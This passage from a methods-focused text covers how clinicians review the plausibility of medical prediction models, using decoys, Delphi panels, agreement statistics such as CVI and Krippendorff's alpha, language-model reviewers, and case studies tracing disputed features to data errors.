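Clinicians also explain odd findings routinely in their work, and most can find a reason for a curve whether it rises or falls. Calling the curve implausible takes more effort than accepting it, because somebody will ask why.

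A high score on such a question is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians at one hospital rated a model's SHAP explanations on seven statements, and the averages ranged from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5. The paper rightly calls this preliminary. The clinicians did not also rate explanations with the features shuffled, so we don't know whether those would have scored lower.

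Decoys, which are features the model doesn't use, show how readily a reviewer approves features in general. Suppose a reviewer says that 17 of the 20 features a model uses make sense, but also approves 14 of 20 decoys (these numbers are invented). The reviewer was then only about 1.2 times as likely to approve a real feature as a decoy, so the approvals give almost no evidence about the model. If the reviewer had approved only 4 decoys, the approvals would give considerable evidence.

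### Four ways of asking

| Method | What reviewers see before answering | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating after seeing | The model's features or curves | Reviewers can explain almost anything |
| Stating the direction first | Only the feature's name and definition | Takes longer, and expectations may be wrong |
| Blinded rating with decoys | Used and unused features, mixed | An unused feature may be a real risk factor |
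| Delphi rounds | A summary of the group's earlier answers | Later answers are not independent |

Asking reviewers to state the direction they expect before they see the model's curve is the easiest improvement on having them rate the curve afterwards. If the model's curve falls above a creatinine of 5, a reviewer who sketched a steadily rising one can't later claim to have expected the fall. The developers have to lock the answers before they reveal anything. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used a similar lock for a related task. Four hospital specialists compared pairs of explanations in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. They locked their scores for clinical reasoning and usefulness before seeing the source analyses, then judged whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

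A feature that the model dropped can be a poor decoy. The model may have dropped a genuine risk factor because it already had a closely correlated one, as with eGFR and creatinine, and a reviewer who calls the dropped factor plausible hasn't made a mistake. Better decoys are candidate features that aren't correlated with any feature in the model or associated with the outcome in the data. To test whether reviewers notice when an effect runs in the wrong direction, developers can turn some of the curves upside down. They should tell reviewers beforehand that the set contains false items, but not how many.

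### Blinded rating in practice

In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) ran one of the more careful blinded reviews. Their neural network, CLOUT, uses intensive-care patients' diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory results to predict death. Its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how far the predicted risk fell.

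The researchers showed physicians features from across the ranking, not only the top. They picked one patient at random, sorted that patient's features into three bands (the top 20, those ranked 20 to 50, and the rest), and drew four from each. They took another 18 from similar bands in a ranking for the whole population. Five physicians (four internists and a cardiologist) received the 30 features in random order and scored each for clinical relevance from 1 to 5, without knowing the ranks or the purpose of the exercise. The low-ranked features served somewhat as decoys, although the model did use them.

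For the 12 features from the single patient, the physicians' scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with CLOUT's, 0.52 with logistic regression's and 0.71 with each other's. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) For the population ranking, the correlations with CLOUT were −0.19 for diagnosis codes, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results, meaning that the physicians tended to give higher scores to the features that the model ranked lower.

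Rongali and colleagues say that this isn't surprising, because many severe conditions are rare. Rarity is probably part of the explanation, since averaging over all patients pushes such conditions down the ranking. But in that case the physicians may have been judging something different from what the ranking measured, and asking them about "relevance" didn't make clear which to judge. It would have been clearer to ask, "How much would this raise the risk of a patient who has it?"

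The paper says that the results strongly support CLOUT's risk factors, which is too strong a claim for 12 features from one patient. With so few features, even the correlation of 0.64 between CLOUT and the physicians' average score is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The abstract also says that physicians agreed with CLOUT significantly more than with logistic regression. But the significant test in the paper compares the physicians' agreement with each other to their agreement with logistic regression. Choosing features spread across CLOUT's ranking, and not the regression's, probably helped CLOUT as well.

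One physician often disagreed with the rest. This reviewer gave a 2 to encephalopathy (a disturbance of brain function) and to lactulose enemas, while all the others gave both at least a 4. Without this reviewer, the average correlation with CLOUT rises from 0.58 to 0.68. The physician may have been careless, or may have reasoned that enemas don't cause death. Nobody can tell, because reviewers gave only numbers, not reasons. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), in which physicians checked chatbot answers for safety, had better grounds for excluding one of its three reviewers. That physician had called 5.8% of the answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% in another, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items.

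Rongali and colleagues also found that CLOUT predicted a high risk of death for patients prescribed a scopolamine patch. Doctors use the patch to reduce airway secretions in dying patients, so it is a proxy for palliative care. A physician asked to rate its clinical relevance to death could defend a score of 1 because the drug is harmless here, or a 5 because the patients are dying.

### A Delphi panel

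In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The anonymity stops a senior consultant from swaying the other experts. Pienaar, Sempa and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Elicitation of domain knowledge for a machine learning model* to choose features for a model to identify critically ill children in South Africa. The panel had three paediatric intensive-care specialists, six paediatricians and three anaesthetists. Eleven of the twelve answered in each round.

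The first round used open questions, including "In your clinical experience, what findings are predictive of severe illness in children?" Seven experts named a fast pulse, seven named laboured breathing, five named low blood sugar and only two named malnutrition. In the next two rounds, the experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with including each variable. The researchers counted 75% agreement as consensus. They had fixed the number of rounds in advance, so they couldn't keep going until everyone agreed.

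The lead researcher then combined the panel's answers with findings from 154 published papers to reach a final list of 21 features. One of them, HIV status, doesn't appear among the first-round answers. The researchers added it because HIV is so common in South Africa.

All twelve experts on the panel were specialist doctors, even though one rule was that a nurse or general practitioner must be able to collect every feature. The researchers had also sent the experts a table of variables from existing models before the first round, so the answers to the open question weren't entirely unprompted.

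Consensus rules can also exclude a good objection, so an objection from a single expert may be worth following up. One of the eleven experts asked for features that don't depend on the treatment given, but one person can't meet a 75% agreement threshold. The final list still includes respiratory support, with "intubated" as one of its values, and the model predicts death or admission to intensive care. An intubated child usually needs intensive care, so the feature may partly record a decision that doctors have already made.

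This panel chose features for a model that hadn't been built yet. To review a finished model in the same way, developers could ask the panel the open question first, then have it rate the model's features mixed with decoys. They could keep the first-round ratings as the independent ones, since later ratings show what the panelists settled on after seeing each other's views.

### Questions for the form

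The wording below is for a model that predicts death in hospital and runs at 8 a.m. every day.

| Topic | Question | Best placed to answer | A fault it could catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Do you know of evidence linking this feature to death in hospital? (Yes, from research / yes, from my own practice / no / I know of evidence against it) | Specialists | A chance correlation |
| Direction | Two patients match on every other feature listed. Is the one with the higher value more likely to die, less likely, or does it depend on the range? Please sketch the curve. | Specialists | Asthma as protective |
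| Availability | At 8 a.m., would this value already be in the record? (Always / sometimes / never) | Nurses and data staff | The brain bleed |
| Reason | What is the most likely reason for a link? Could decisions to test, treat or record produce it? | Nurses and specialists | The scopolamine patch |

Every question also needs a "can't judge" option, or reviewers will guess about things outside their expertise, such as a cardiologist about charting or a nurse about rare diseases. For yes-or-no features such as asthma, the direction question should compare a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't.

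The phrase about matching patients matters because the risk functions of an additive model show the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. A reviewer who imagines patients in general may correctly expect a different curve. Features that are nearly the same measurement should stay grouped here too, because no two real patients could match on one and differ much on the other.

After the reviewers lock their answers, they see the model's curve and are asked where it differs from their sketch and whether the difference could harm a patient if staff acted on the prediction. With 30 features, the four questions in the table already require 120 answers per person, so it is reasonable to send each profession only the questions it can answer.

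### Language models as reviewers

A language model will answer these questions for thousands of features at very little cost. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposed using language models to supply an expert's expectations for the simple linear models that clinicians already know. Feng and colleagues' second model had assigned higher risk to a normal score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. In the next round, they accepted a feature only if its direction matched the one a language model gave, and the AUC stayed at 0.90. This is a sensible filter, but the agreement in direction no longer counts as evidence for the model, because the procedure would have rejected any feature that disagreed.

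How well language models do depends on what researchers compare them with. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight of them with an established model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Across 129 invented cases, the language models scored between 0.59 and 0.81 on how closely their weighting of the risk factors matched the established model's. This kind of test partly measures memory, because the established model is published. Hiding its name may not help much. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to weight the nine components of a published score for blood clots in the lung. They didn't name the score, but a language model could recognise it from the components.

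Comparisons of language-model judges with clinicians give mixed results. In the study of chatbot safety that excluded a physician, the main language-model judge rated 44% of answers unsafe, while the majority of physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The model flagged every answer that the physicians did, but about 85% of its flags were false alarms. In the study with locked scores, the four specialists, by majority vote, favoured the same explanation method as a language model on all three criteria. Neither study had clinicians and a language model judge the same list of features, which is the comparison a plausibility review needs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such uses, warns that fluent medical wording can hide shallow clinical reasoning. In some studies, the judges confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones.

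Asking several language models doesn't solve this. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026) had language models play the experts in a medical Delphi study. They agreed with each other more than the human panelists had, which the paper treats as a sign that the method is feasible. Zou and Liu's results in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) are a reason to discount that agreement. They asked language models how strongly each feature should affect an outcome, using housing data as well as medical data, and compared the answers with estimates from the full datasets. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, different companies' models and rephrased questions, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Physicians who agree may also share a mistake from medical school, but the risk seems greater with language models because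 they were probably trained on much the same papers.

Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own rather than with the other features held fixed. Zou and Liu found that changing the prompt didn't correct this, so the wording about matching patients may help human reviewers more than it helps language models.

When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same neutral answer every time, so everything useful in its earlier answers had come from the names. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) found that meaningful names could improve a language model's choice of features, though language models did not consistently outperform older statistical methods. A language model that sees only a label such as "creatinine, highest in 24 hours" can recall what researchers have published about creatinine. It will tend to approve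 known risk factors and doubt new ones, much as the Zurich doctors did.

In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a language model scored candidate features for predicting acute kidney injury from 1 to 5. It was instructed to act as a domain expert and to penalise redundant artefacts of the medical record. Its scores helped identify blood transfusion as a predictor, which the standard method had missed. The paper counts this as a success because kidney research has already documented the link. This helps when building a model from limited data, but it adds less as a review, since a literature search would have found the same link. Staff also decide who gets a transfusion, so somebody still has to ask why these patients received one.

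Language models are therefore most useful for writing down, before anyone sees the curves, what the literature would predict, and for flagging curves that a clinician should review. Newer models will have more medical knowledge, but the fact that explained the "brain bleed" feature was in the transfer records of two children's emergency departments, not in any textbook. To find it, a language model would need access to those records and a reason to search them.

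## Measuring agreement among reviewers and with the model

After the reviewers return their forms, developers can measure how well the reviewers agree with each other and with the model. These need separate statistics, because reviewers can be unanimous about a faulty model, and a model can closely match one clinician whose colleagues would have answered differently.

### The content validity index

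Nurse researchers use the content validity index (CVI) to check whether the items on a questionnaire belong there. Each expert rates an item from 1 to 4, and the index is the share of experts who gave it a 3 or a 4. The CVI also suits the relevance question on a review form. If four of five nurses rate a feature's relevance 3 or 4, its CVI is 0.80.

Some of that agreement could be luck, so *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) proposed a correction. Suppose each nurse had tossed a coin instead of thinking. Five coins can land in 32 equally likely ways, and 5 of those give exactly four approvals, so the chance is 5/32, or about 0.16. The corrected value is the agreement above chance, divided by the most it could have been:

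(0.80 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.76

Researchers still use this formula. *The home medication review (HMR) checklist*, from 2026, counts any corrected value above 0.74 as excellent. The 2007 paper suggests a threshold of 0.78 for the uncorrected index, which allows one dissenter on a panel of five but none on a panel of three or four.

The weak part of the correction is its coin-flip assumption, because clinicians asked about medical variables probably say yes much more than half the time. The invented reviewer approved 14 of 20 decoys, or 70%. If five such reviewers judged a feature that the model doesn't use, there is a 53% chance that at least four would approve it, compared with 19% if they flipped coins. A team that included decoys can calculate this chance from its own reviewers' answers, and the result is more informative than the corrected index.

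A high CVI also applies only to the question on the form. Asthma would probably score a perfect 1.00 for relevance to deaths from pneumonia, even though the Pittsburgh model had the direction of its effect backwards.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The CVI describes one feature at a time. To summarise a panel's agreement over all the features, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often reviewers disagreed about the same feature with how often they would have disagreed if their answers were shuffled among the features. Alpha is 1 if they never disagreed, 0 if they disagreed as often as shuffled answers would, and negative if they disagreed more often. It works for any number of reviewers, allows for skipped questions, and can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Many studies instead report Fleiss's kappa, which applies much the same idea to categorical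 answers.

Alpha can be low even when reviewers agree about nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers judge 20 features and each rejects a different one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, yet alpha is −0.03, because randomly shuffled answers would also agree about 90% of the time. If both had rejected the same feature, alpha would be 1. So when reviewers approve almost everything, alpha depends on a few rejections. These rejections matter most in a search for faults, but changing one of them to an approval can move alpha from 1 to 0.

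Raw percentages have the opposite problem, because they can be high even when the agreement is no better than chance. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored AI triage advice for patients on scales from 1 to 6. They gave the same score 48.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. But two people choosing at random among 4, 5 and 6 would come within one point 78% of the time, and the clinicians did so 77.5% of the time when scoring the accuracy of the diagnosis. Developers should report the raw percentage, alpha and the share of approvals together, since any one of them can mislead.

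### Twelve doctors and eight curves

Doctors can understand a model's curves and still disagree about which ones to keep. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained an additive model on intensive-care records from Boston to predict death in hospital. Its features were the average and standard deviation of 17 routine measurements over the first 48 hours of a stay. The model had an AUC of 0.85 and 68 risk functions, half for single features and half for pairs.

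The researchers picked eight of these functions, four that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department at University Hospital Münster first watched a ten-minute video about such models. For each function, they then read off values and marked three to five statements about it as right or wrong, for example that a breathing rate of around 20 carries the lowest risk. Finally, they answered the question "Would you include this risk function for in-hospital mortality prediction?"

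The doctors read off values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. When asked how sure they were that they understood a function, their median answer was "certain". Their agreement on which functions to include was almost exactly what shuffled answers would have produced.

| Doctors | Statements judged correctly | Alpha for inclusion (95% interval) |
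| --- | --- | --- |
| Four with a scientific background | 82% | 0.21 (−0.21 to 0.52) |
| Four specialists | 89% | −0.06 (−0.22 to 0.08) |
| Four residents | 78% | −0.12 (−0.29 to 0.02) |
| All twelve | 83% | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10) |

The intervals for the small groups are too wide to rank them. But the specialists, who understood the functions best, showed no sign of agreeing about them, so better training in reading curves probably wouldn't have increased agreement.

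Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question was so open-ended. They attribute the disagreement to the doctors' different standards. Some included many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only functions that reflected their medical knowledge.

Different standards may not be the whole explanation. If six doctors had included all eight functions and the other six only the four sound ones, alpha would have been 0.28, well above the study's interval. With ten lenient doctors and two strict ones, it would have been 0.02, close to the real result. Different standards are therefore enough to explain the result if nearly all the doctors were lenient. If the two groups were closer in size, the doctors must also have disagreed about which functions were wrong. The number of doctors who included each function would help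 to settle this, but the paper doesn't report it. Real disagreement is quite possible, since the researchers themselves found it hard to decide which functions went against medical knowledge.

Newer work shows a similar result. The four clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* also rated the plausibility of clinical patterns that the method had extracted from prediction models. Their average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but Fleiss's kappa for the individual items was only 0.04, 0.18 and −0.06. The paper attributes this to differences in rating style, which is plausible because if one clinician mostly gives 5s and another mostly 4s, the average is high and kappa is near zero. But it would also mean that the ratings are of little use for judging which patterns were more plausible than others.

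Clinicians can agree well on how clear and useful an explanation is. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated four ways of explaining a heart-disease model on these qualities, with an alpha of 0.71. They did not judge whether the model was right.

### Would agreed criteria help?

When the Münster researchers sorted the functions themselves, they called a function contrary to medical knowledge only if it clearly contradicted that knowledge in a relevant range of values. The questionnaire gave the doctors no such rule. A team could write one in advance, ask reviewers only whether and where a curve contradicts what they know, and then apply the rule to decide whether to exclude the curve. Differences in strictness would then no longer affect the reviewers' answers, and any remaining disagreement would be about medicine.

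The evidence that this works is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. No two experts gave the same answer on 7.7% of the specific multiple-choice questions and 19.8% of the broader ratings. The number of possible answers may explain part of that gap, because three people choosing at random would all differ 22% of the time with three options and 48% with five.

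Disagreement over open questions is also hard to predict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to predict when physicians would disagree about chatbots' answers to health questions, and its best predictor had an AUC of only 0.58. An earlier study reached 0.78 when predicting disagreement on a structured task, grading eye images for diabetic damage. If reviewing features is more like judging chatbots' answers, a team can't safely save time by sending only the features that seem difficult to a second reviewer.

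Criteria can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. If the rule were "exclude any curve that doesn't rise steadily", alpha would be close to 1, but the panel would throw out a correct heart-rate curve, which doesn't rise steadily because very low rates are dangerous too. Teams should test their criteria on a few curves with known faults, such as curves turned upside down, to check that agreement rises because reviewers catch more of the faults.

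### Comparing the model's ranking with a clinician's

Researchers often compare reviewers with the model using Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the features once by their importance in the model and once by the clinician's rating. The correlation runs from 1, when the two orders are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Ranks are useful here because importance scores and ratings have different units. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, which compares five models with each other, gives a similar reason, which is that the order of the features matters and the scale of their scores does not.

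The correlation gives the top of the list no special weight. With ten features, swapping the first and second lowers it from 1 to 0.99, and so does swapping the ninth and tenth. A reviewer would care much more about the first swap. When the importance scores are average absolute SHAP values, the correlation also ignores the direction of each effect.

*Temporal Fusion Nexus* (Kumar, Rauch and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a model that predicts loss of the transplanted kidney, rejection and death, built on the records of 3,382 kidney transplants in Berlin. One clinician with more than 20 years of experience rated each feature's relevance to each outcome, independently of the model. The correlation between these ratings and SHAP was 0.62 for kidney loss, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death.

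For kidney loss, the model ranked creatinine and eGFR highest. The clinician also considered protein in the urine and anti-rejection drugs relevant, in agreement with the model. Both ranked sex and blood group low, but they clearly disagreed about the leukocyte (white blood cell) count. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the correlation was weaker for death because the data mostly describe the kidney, while patients die of many causes.

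With the model's 26 features, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.42 with one from about 0 to 0.7. Fewer features make the estimate more uncertain. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* notes that with 12 features, a correlation must exceed 0.576 to differ significantly from zero. That paper also compared three ways of ranking the same features and found correlations between the rankings from −0.46 to 0.24. A clinician could therefore appear to agree or disagree with a model depending on which explanation method the developers chose.

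The kidney comparison also leaves out the doctors' notes, which the model uses along with the 26 features. Adding the notes raised the model's AUC by about 0.06 for both loss of the kidney and rejection. Nobody could say which parts of the notes mattered, so the clinician had no features from them to rate.

### What one rater can show

A single clinician can find a fault. If the only reviewer says that a value won't be in the record at 8 a.m., and the data staff confirm it, the developers don't need a second clinician's opinion. Likewise, the disagreement over leukocytes gives Kumar and colleagues something to investigate.

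With only one clinician, we can't tell whether the model disagrees with medical opinion in general or just with that clinician. We also can't tell whether a correlation of 0.62 is good. The physicians who reviewed CLOUT had an average correlation of 0.71 with each other, so the model's 0.58 looked respectable. If two transplant specialists typically correlate at 0.65, then 0.62 is about as much agreement as anyone could expect, but if they correlate at 0.9, the model's ranking is unusual. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one expert limits the result and recommend using several. Even a second rater would have provided a first estimate of how much specialists agree with each other.

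### Comparing short lists

Asking clinicians for their top few features takes less time than having them rate all of them. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, did this for a working group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Eight clinicians reviewed ten synthetic patients. For each patient, they judged the risk of a heart attack and named the features that had influenced them most, then saw the model's prediction and an explanation from LIME. LIME is a method that fits a simple model to predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient.

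These are the counts for three high-risk patients whom both the model and the clinicians classified correctly.

| Patient | Model's top three features | Clinicians (of 8) with each in their top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Diabetes, angina, weight | 5, 6, 2 |
| 2 | Angina, atrial fibrillation, weight | 7, 2, 4 |
| 3 | Diabetes, angina, atrial fibrillation | 4, 4, 3 |

The paper describes the agreement on key features as strong. Assuming each clinician named three features per patient, 37 of their 72 choices matched the model's, or about half. Choosing at random from all 22 variables in the data would give 14%. But no doctor chooses that way, and if clinicians consider only eight obvious candidates, chance alone would give 38%. The clinicians also saw the model's explanation for each patient before moving on to the next, so by the third patient they could have learned from two explanations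 which features the model tended to use.

Agreement was lower for the low-risk patients. For two of them, six clinicians pointed to slightly raised cholesterol and erectile dysfunction, while the model relied on the absence of angina. The model classified four of the five low-risk patients correctly, while the majority of clinicians classified only one correctly. In these cases, a closer match with the clinicians might have made the model worse.

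Alattal and colleagues also listed the top five features of three different models, and only angina appeared in all three lists. Some of that variation comes from how they ranked the features. Age was first or second in two of the models but missing from the logistic regression's list. They ordered that list by odds ratio, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds. The odds ratio for age covers a single year, so a value of 1.07 (an invented figure) looks small next to the 2.2 for rheumatoid arthritis, but it compounds to 7.6 over thirty years.

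Some comparisons check the overlap in only one direction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that checked whether an explanation contained everything the clinicians considered significant, but not whether it contained anything else. An explanation that listed every feature would pass that test. For a safety review, extra features matter more than missing ones, because something like the scopolamine patch would be among the extras.

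### How many matches to expect by chance

Papers often report that most of a model's top features are known risk factors. How informative this is depends on how many of the candidate features were known risk factors. If eight of a model's top ten features are known risk factors, for example, that is more informative when few of the candidates were known risk factors than when most were.

| | 40 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
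| --- | --- | --- |
| Known risk factors in the pool | 32 | 50 |
| Average number in a random ten | 8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of eight or more in a random ten | 69% | About 1 in a billion |
| Known risk factors among the features outside the top ten | 24 of 30 (80%) | 42 of 990 (4%) |

Eight matches out of ten is what chance alone would produce on average in the pool of 40, but far more than the 0.5 expected in the pool of 1,000. The correction used for the CVI can be applied here too, by dividing the number of matches above chance by the highest number possible above chance. This gives (8 − 8) / (10 − 8) = 0 for the small pool and (8 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5) = 0.79 for the large one.

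Small pools of sensible variables are common in medicine. In *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making Using White Box*, Dingle (2023) trained seven models to predict death in intensive care from the same 17 measurements that the Münster team used. They include blood pressure, oxygen saturation and consciousness scores, and intensive-care staff monitor nearly all of them because they bear on survival. Four experts found that the two models Dingle considered best had the expected priorities, but almost any ranking of those 17 measurements would have put familiar ones at the top. The experts' criticism of the other five models is more informative because it concerned emphasis. They thought those models gave too little weight to low consciousness scores. However, the two favoured models were not consistently better at prediction. At one of the two cut-offs, a criticised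 model had a slightly higher AUC than one of the favourites (0.755 against 0.749).

A larger pool of features doesn't help if nobody counts the known risk factors in it. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) describes a test for language models, built from hospital records with 448 structured features. Three physicians reviewed the 20 features that a selection procedure ranked highest for each of five diseases, and agreed that they were closely tied to how the diseases work. Kappa measures whether the physicians agreed with each other, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the procedure has "exceptional clinical reliability". They could have agreed just as well about a random set of features. To find out whether the procedure did better than chance, the physicians would also need to rate some features it ranked low.

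Developers can do this with little extra work by mixing a random sample of the low-ranked candidates into the form, as they would with decoys. Reviewers also need to decide what counts as "known" before they see the list, because anyone who searches the literature hard enough will find a link between almost any measurement and death.

Even a match far above chance shows only that the model did not pick its features at random, which a good AUC on held-out patients would already have shown. Known risk factors predict the outcome, so a model trained to predict it will tend to find them, whether or not it has also learned that asthma is protective.

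## Tracing a disputed feature to its source

When reviewers dispute a feature, the developers can't tell at first whether the data, the model or the reviewers are wrong. It is better to work through the possible sources of the feature's effect in order before deciding whether to keep it. Deleting the feature straight away may leave the cause in place, and that cause could also be distorting features that nobody disputed. If the developers keep the feature because someone has thought of a medical reason for it, they are relying on an untested explanation.

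### Nine possible sources

| Possible source | Check | Result that would confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscoding | Look up the original records of some patients with the disputed value | The value stands for something else, and correcting it changes the effect |
| Filled-in missing values | Separate patients with a real measurement from those without | The effect disappears among patients with a real measurement |
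| Changed measurement practice | Plot the feature's average and its share of missing values month by month | There is a sudden jump, and the effect differs before and after it |
| Effect of treatment | Compare patients who received the same treatment | The effect shrinks or reverses |
| Care-process feature | Replace the value with whether and when staff measured it | The model predicts about as well as before |
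| Proxy for social circumstances or hospital | Refit the model within each hospital, and among patients in similar circumstances | The effect disappears within these groups |
| Chance | Repeat the analysis on patients who played no part in building the model | The effect does not recur |
| Mistaken clinician | Search the literature and ask other clinicians who haven't seen the curve | The effect survives the checks above, and research already supports it |
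| Real finding | Write down the expected effect, then test it at other hospitals | The effect recurs there, and research had not reported it |

Checking for data errors comes first because it takes little effort and because errors would make the later comparisons unreliable. For example, comparing patients who received the same treatment is pointless if the treatment column is wrong.

Separating measured from unmeasured patients has a drawback, because patients with complete records are not typical. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class. An effect found only among measured patients may therefore hold only for sicker people.

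Rossetti and colleagues recommend plotting each field over time and comparing wards to look for changes in measurement practice. They also note that hospitals often add a new field to a form without removing the old one, so the same information can move from one column to another. A feature that seems to fade out partway through a dataset may have continued under another name. The measurement itself can also change, as happened with a clotting test at Münster.

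The treatment check often needs information that the model doesn't have. For asthma in pneumonia, developers would need to know which patients went to intensive care. They can use that information for this check but not as a feature. The comparison will be rough because staff give the most intensive treatment to the patients they are most worried about.

A feature can also stand in for where or how patients live. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) mentions dozens of studies showing that cancer patients who live far from a treatment centre get less screening, are more likely to have surgery than chemotherapy, and have worse outcomes. A model trained on such patients could associate surgery with death partly because patients who have surgery tend to live farther away. Comparing patients who live equally far away would show how much of the association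 remains.

Chance is a bigger problem when there are many features. If developers test 100 useless features at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look as if they matter.

Developers can't tell from the model's data whether the clinician is mistaken or the effect is a new finding, because the effect survives every other check in both cases. The difference is whether researchers already knew about it. A disputed feature can also have several sources, so developers shouldn't stop at the first one they confirm. They should correct that fault, look at the effect again and keep searching if it is still surprising.

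### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) is an instructive example of such an investigation. It applied RuleFit to the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The resulting model predicted death in hospital from 17 features, using 126 if-then rules. Each rule describes a group of patients by a few conditions, such as being over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score.

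Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco, who worked in intensive care or on general hospital wards, judged the rules one at a time in random order. For each feature in a rule, they saw the typical value and range among the group of patients who fit the rule, next to the same figures for all patients. They then said whether belonging to the group would greatly lower, moderately lower, not change, moderately raise or greatly raise a patient's risk of death. They did not see how many patients in the group had died. Each clinician took 41 minutes on average to judge all 126 rules, or about 20 seconds per rule.

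The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest observed mortality, and again from lowest to highest by the clinicians' average answer. They then subtracted:

ranking difference = rank by observed mortality − rank by clinicians' estimate

If a rule ranked 30th for mortality and 79th in the clinicians' estimates, its ranking difference would be −49, and the clinicians would have thought the group was in more danger than it was. These two ranks are invented, but −49 was the most negative difference in the study. A positive difference means that they thought the group was safer than it was. The paper's methods section describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but its list of disputed rules follows the order used here.

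Ranks can exaggerate a dispute. If 40 rules all had death rates between 9% and 11%, two of them could be nearly 40 places apart with hardly any difference in risk. Developers should also compare the death rates before investigating a rule.

The clinicians' estimates mostly agreed with the data. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by these estimates, observed mortality rose from each group to the next. They then investigated the 5% of rules at each extreme of disagreement, six where the clinicians' estimate was too high and six where it was too low. This cut-off would select about 12 of the 126 rules even if the model had no faults, so selection is only a reason to investigate a rule.

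### Where the disputes led

One disputed rule described patients with a fast pulse and very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The clinicians ranked its risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the data. The database's maintainers confirmed that when a patient had a breathing tube and staff couldn't assess their responses, the database recorded the lowest possible score. The original dataset didn't record who had a breathing tube, so the researchers identified the same patients in a later release that did.

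| Patients | Number | Died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not intubated, coma score below 8 | 1,236 | 28% |
| Intubated | 6,493 | 19% |

About 20% of the two groups combined died, which is closer to the rate among intubated patients because they made up five in six of the total. The clinicians were right that a very low coma score is dangerous, but for most of these patients the recorded score didn't measure consciousness. More than a thousand papers a year were using this database, and Gennatas and colleagues say the literature had largely ignored the problem.

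Three other disputed rules combined low coma scores with slower heart rates, and the clinicians' estimates were again too high. The paper presents these simply as overestimates, but the miscoding may explain them too, since all three groups include patients with the lowest scores.

The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they are breathing. A high value normally means the lungs are working well, but two rules described patients with high values who died more often than the clinicians expected.

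The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two disputed rules started just above that average, at 336.7 and 342.3, so they included only patients who had had the test. About 60% of tested patients were intubated, compared with about 6% of untested ones.

Among patients with a ratio above 336.7, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. If 60% were intubated, the average would be

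0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% ≈ 9.6%

which is close to the 10% observed for one of the rules. The clinicians had given the right answer for patients who were breathing without a tube. The rule gave the right death rate for a mixture of two very different groups.

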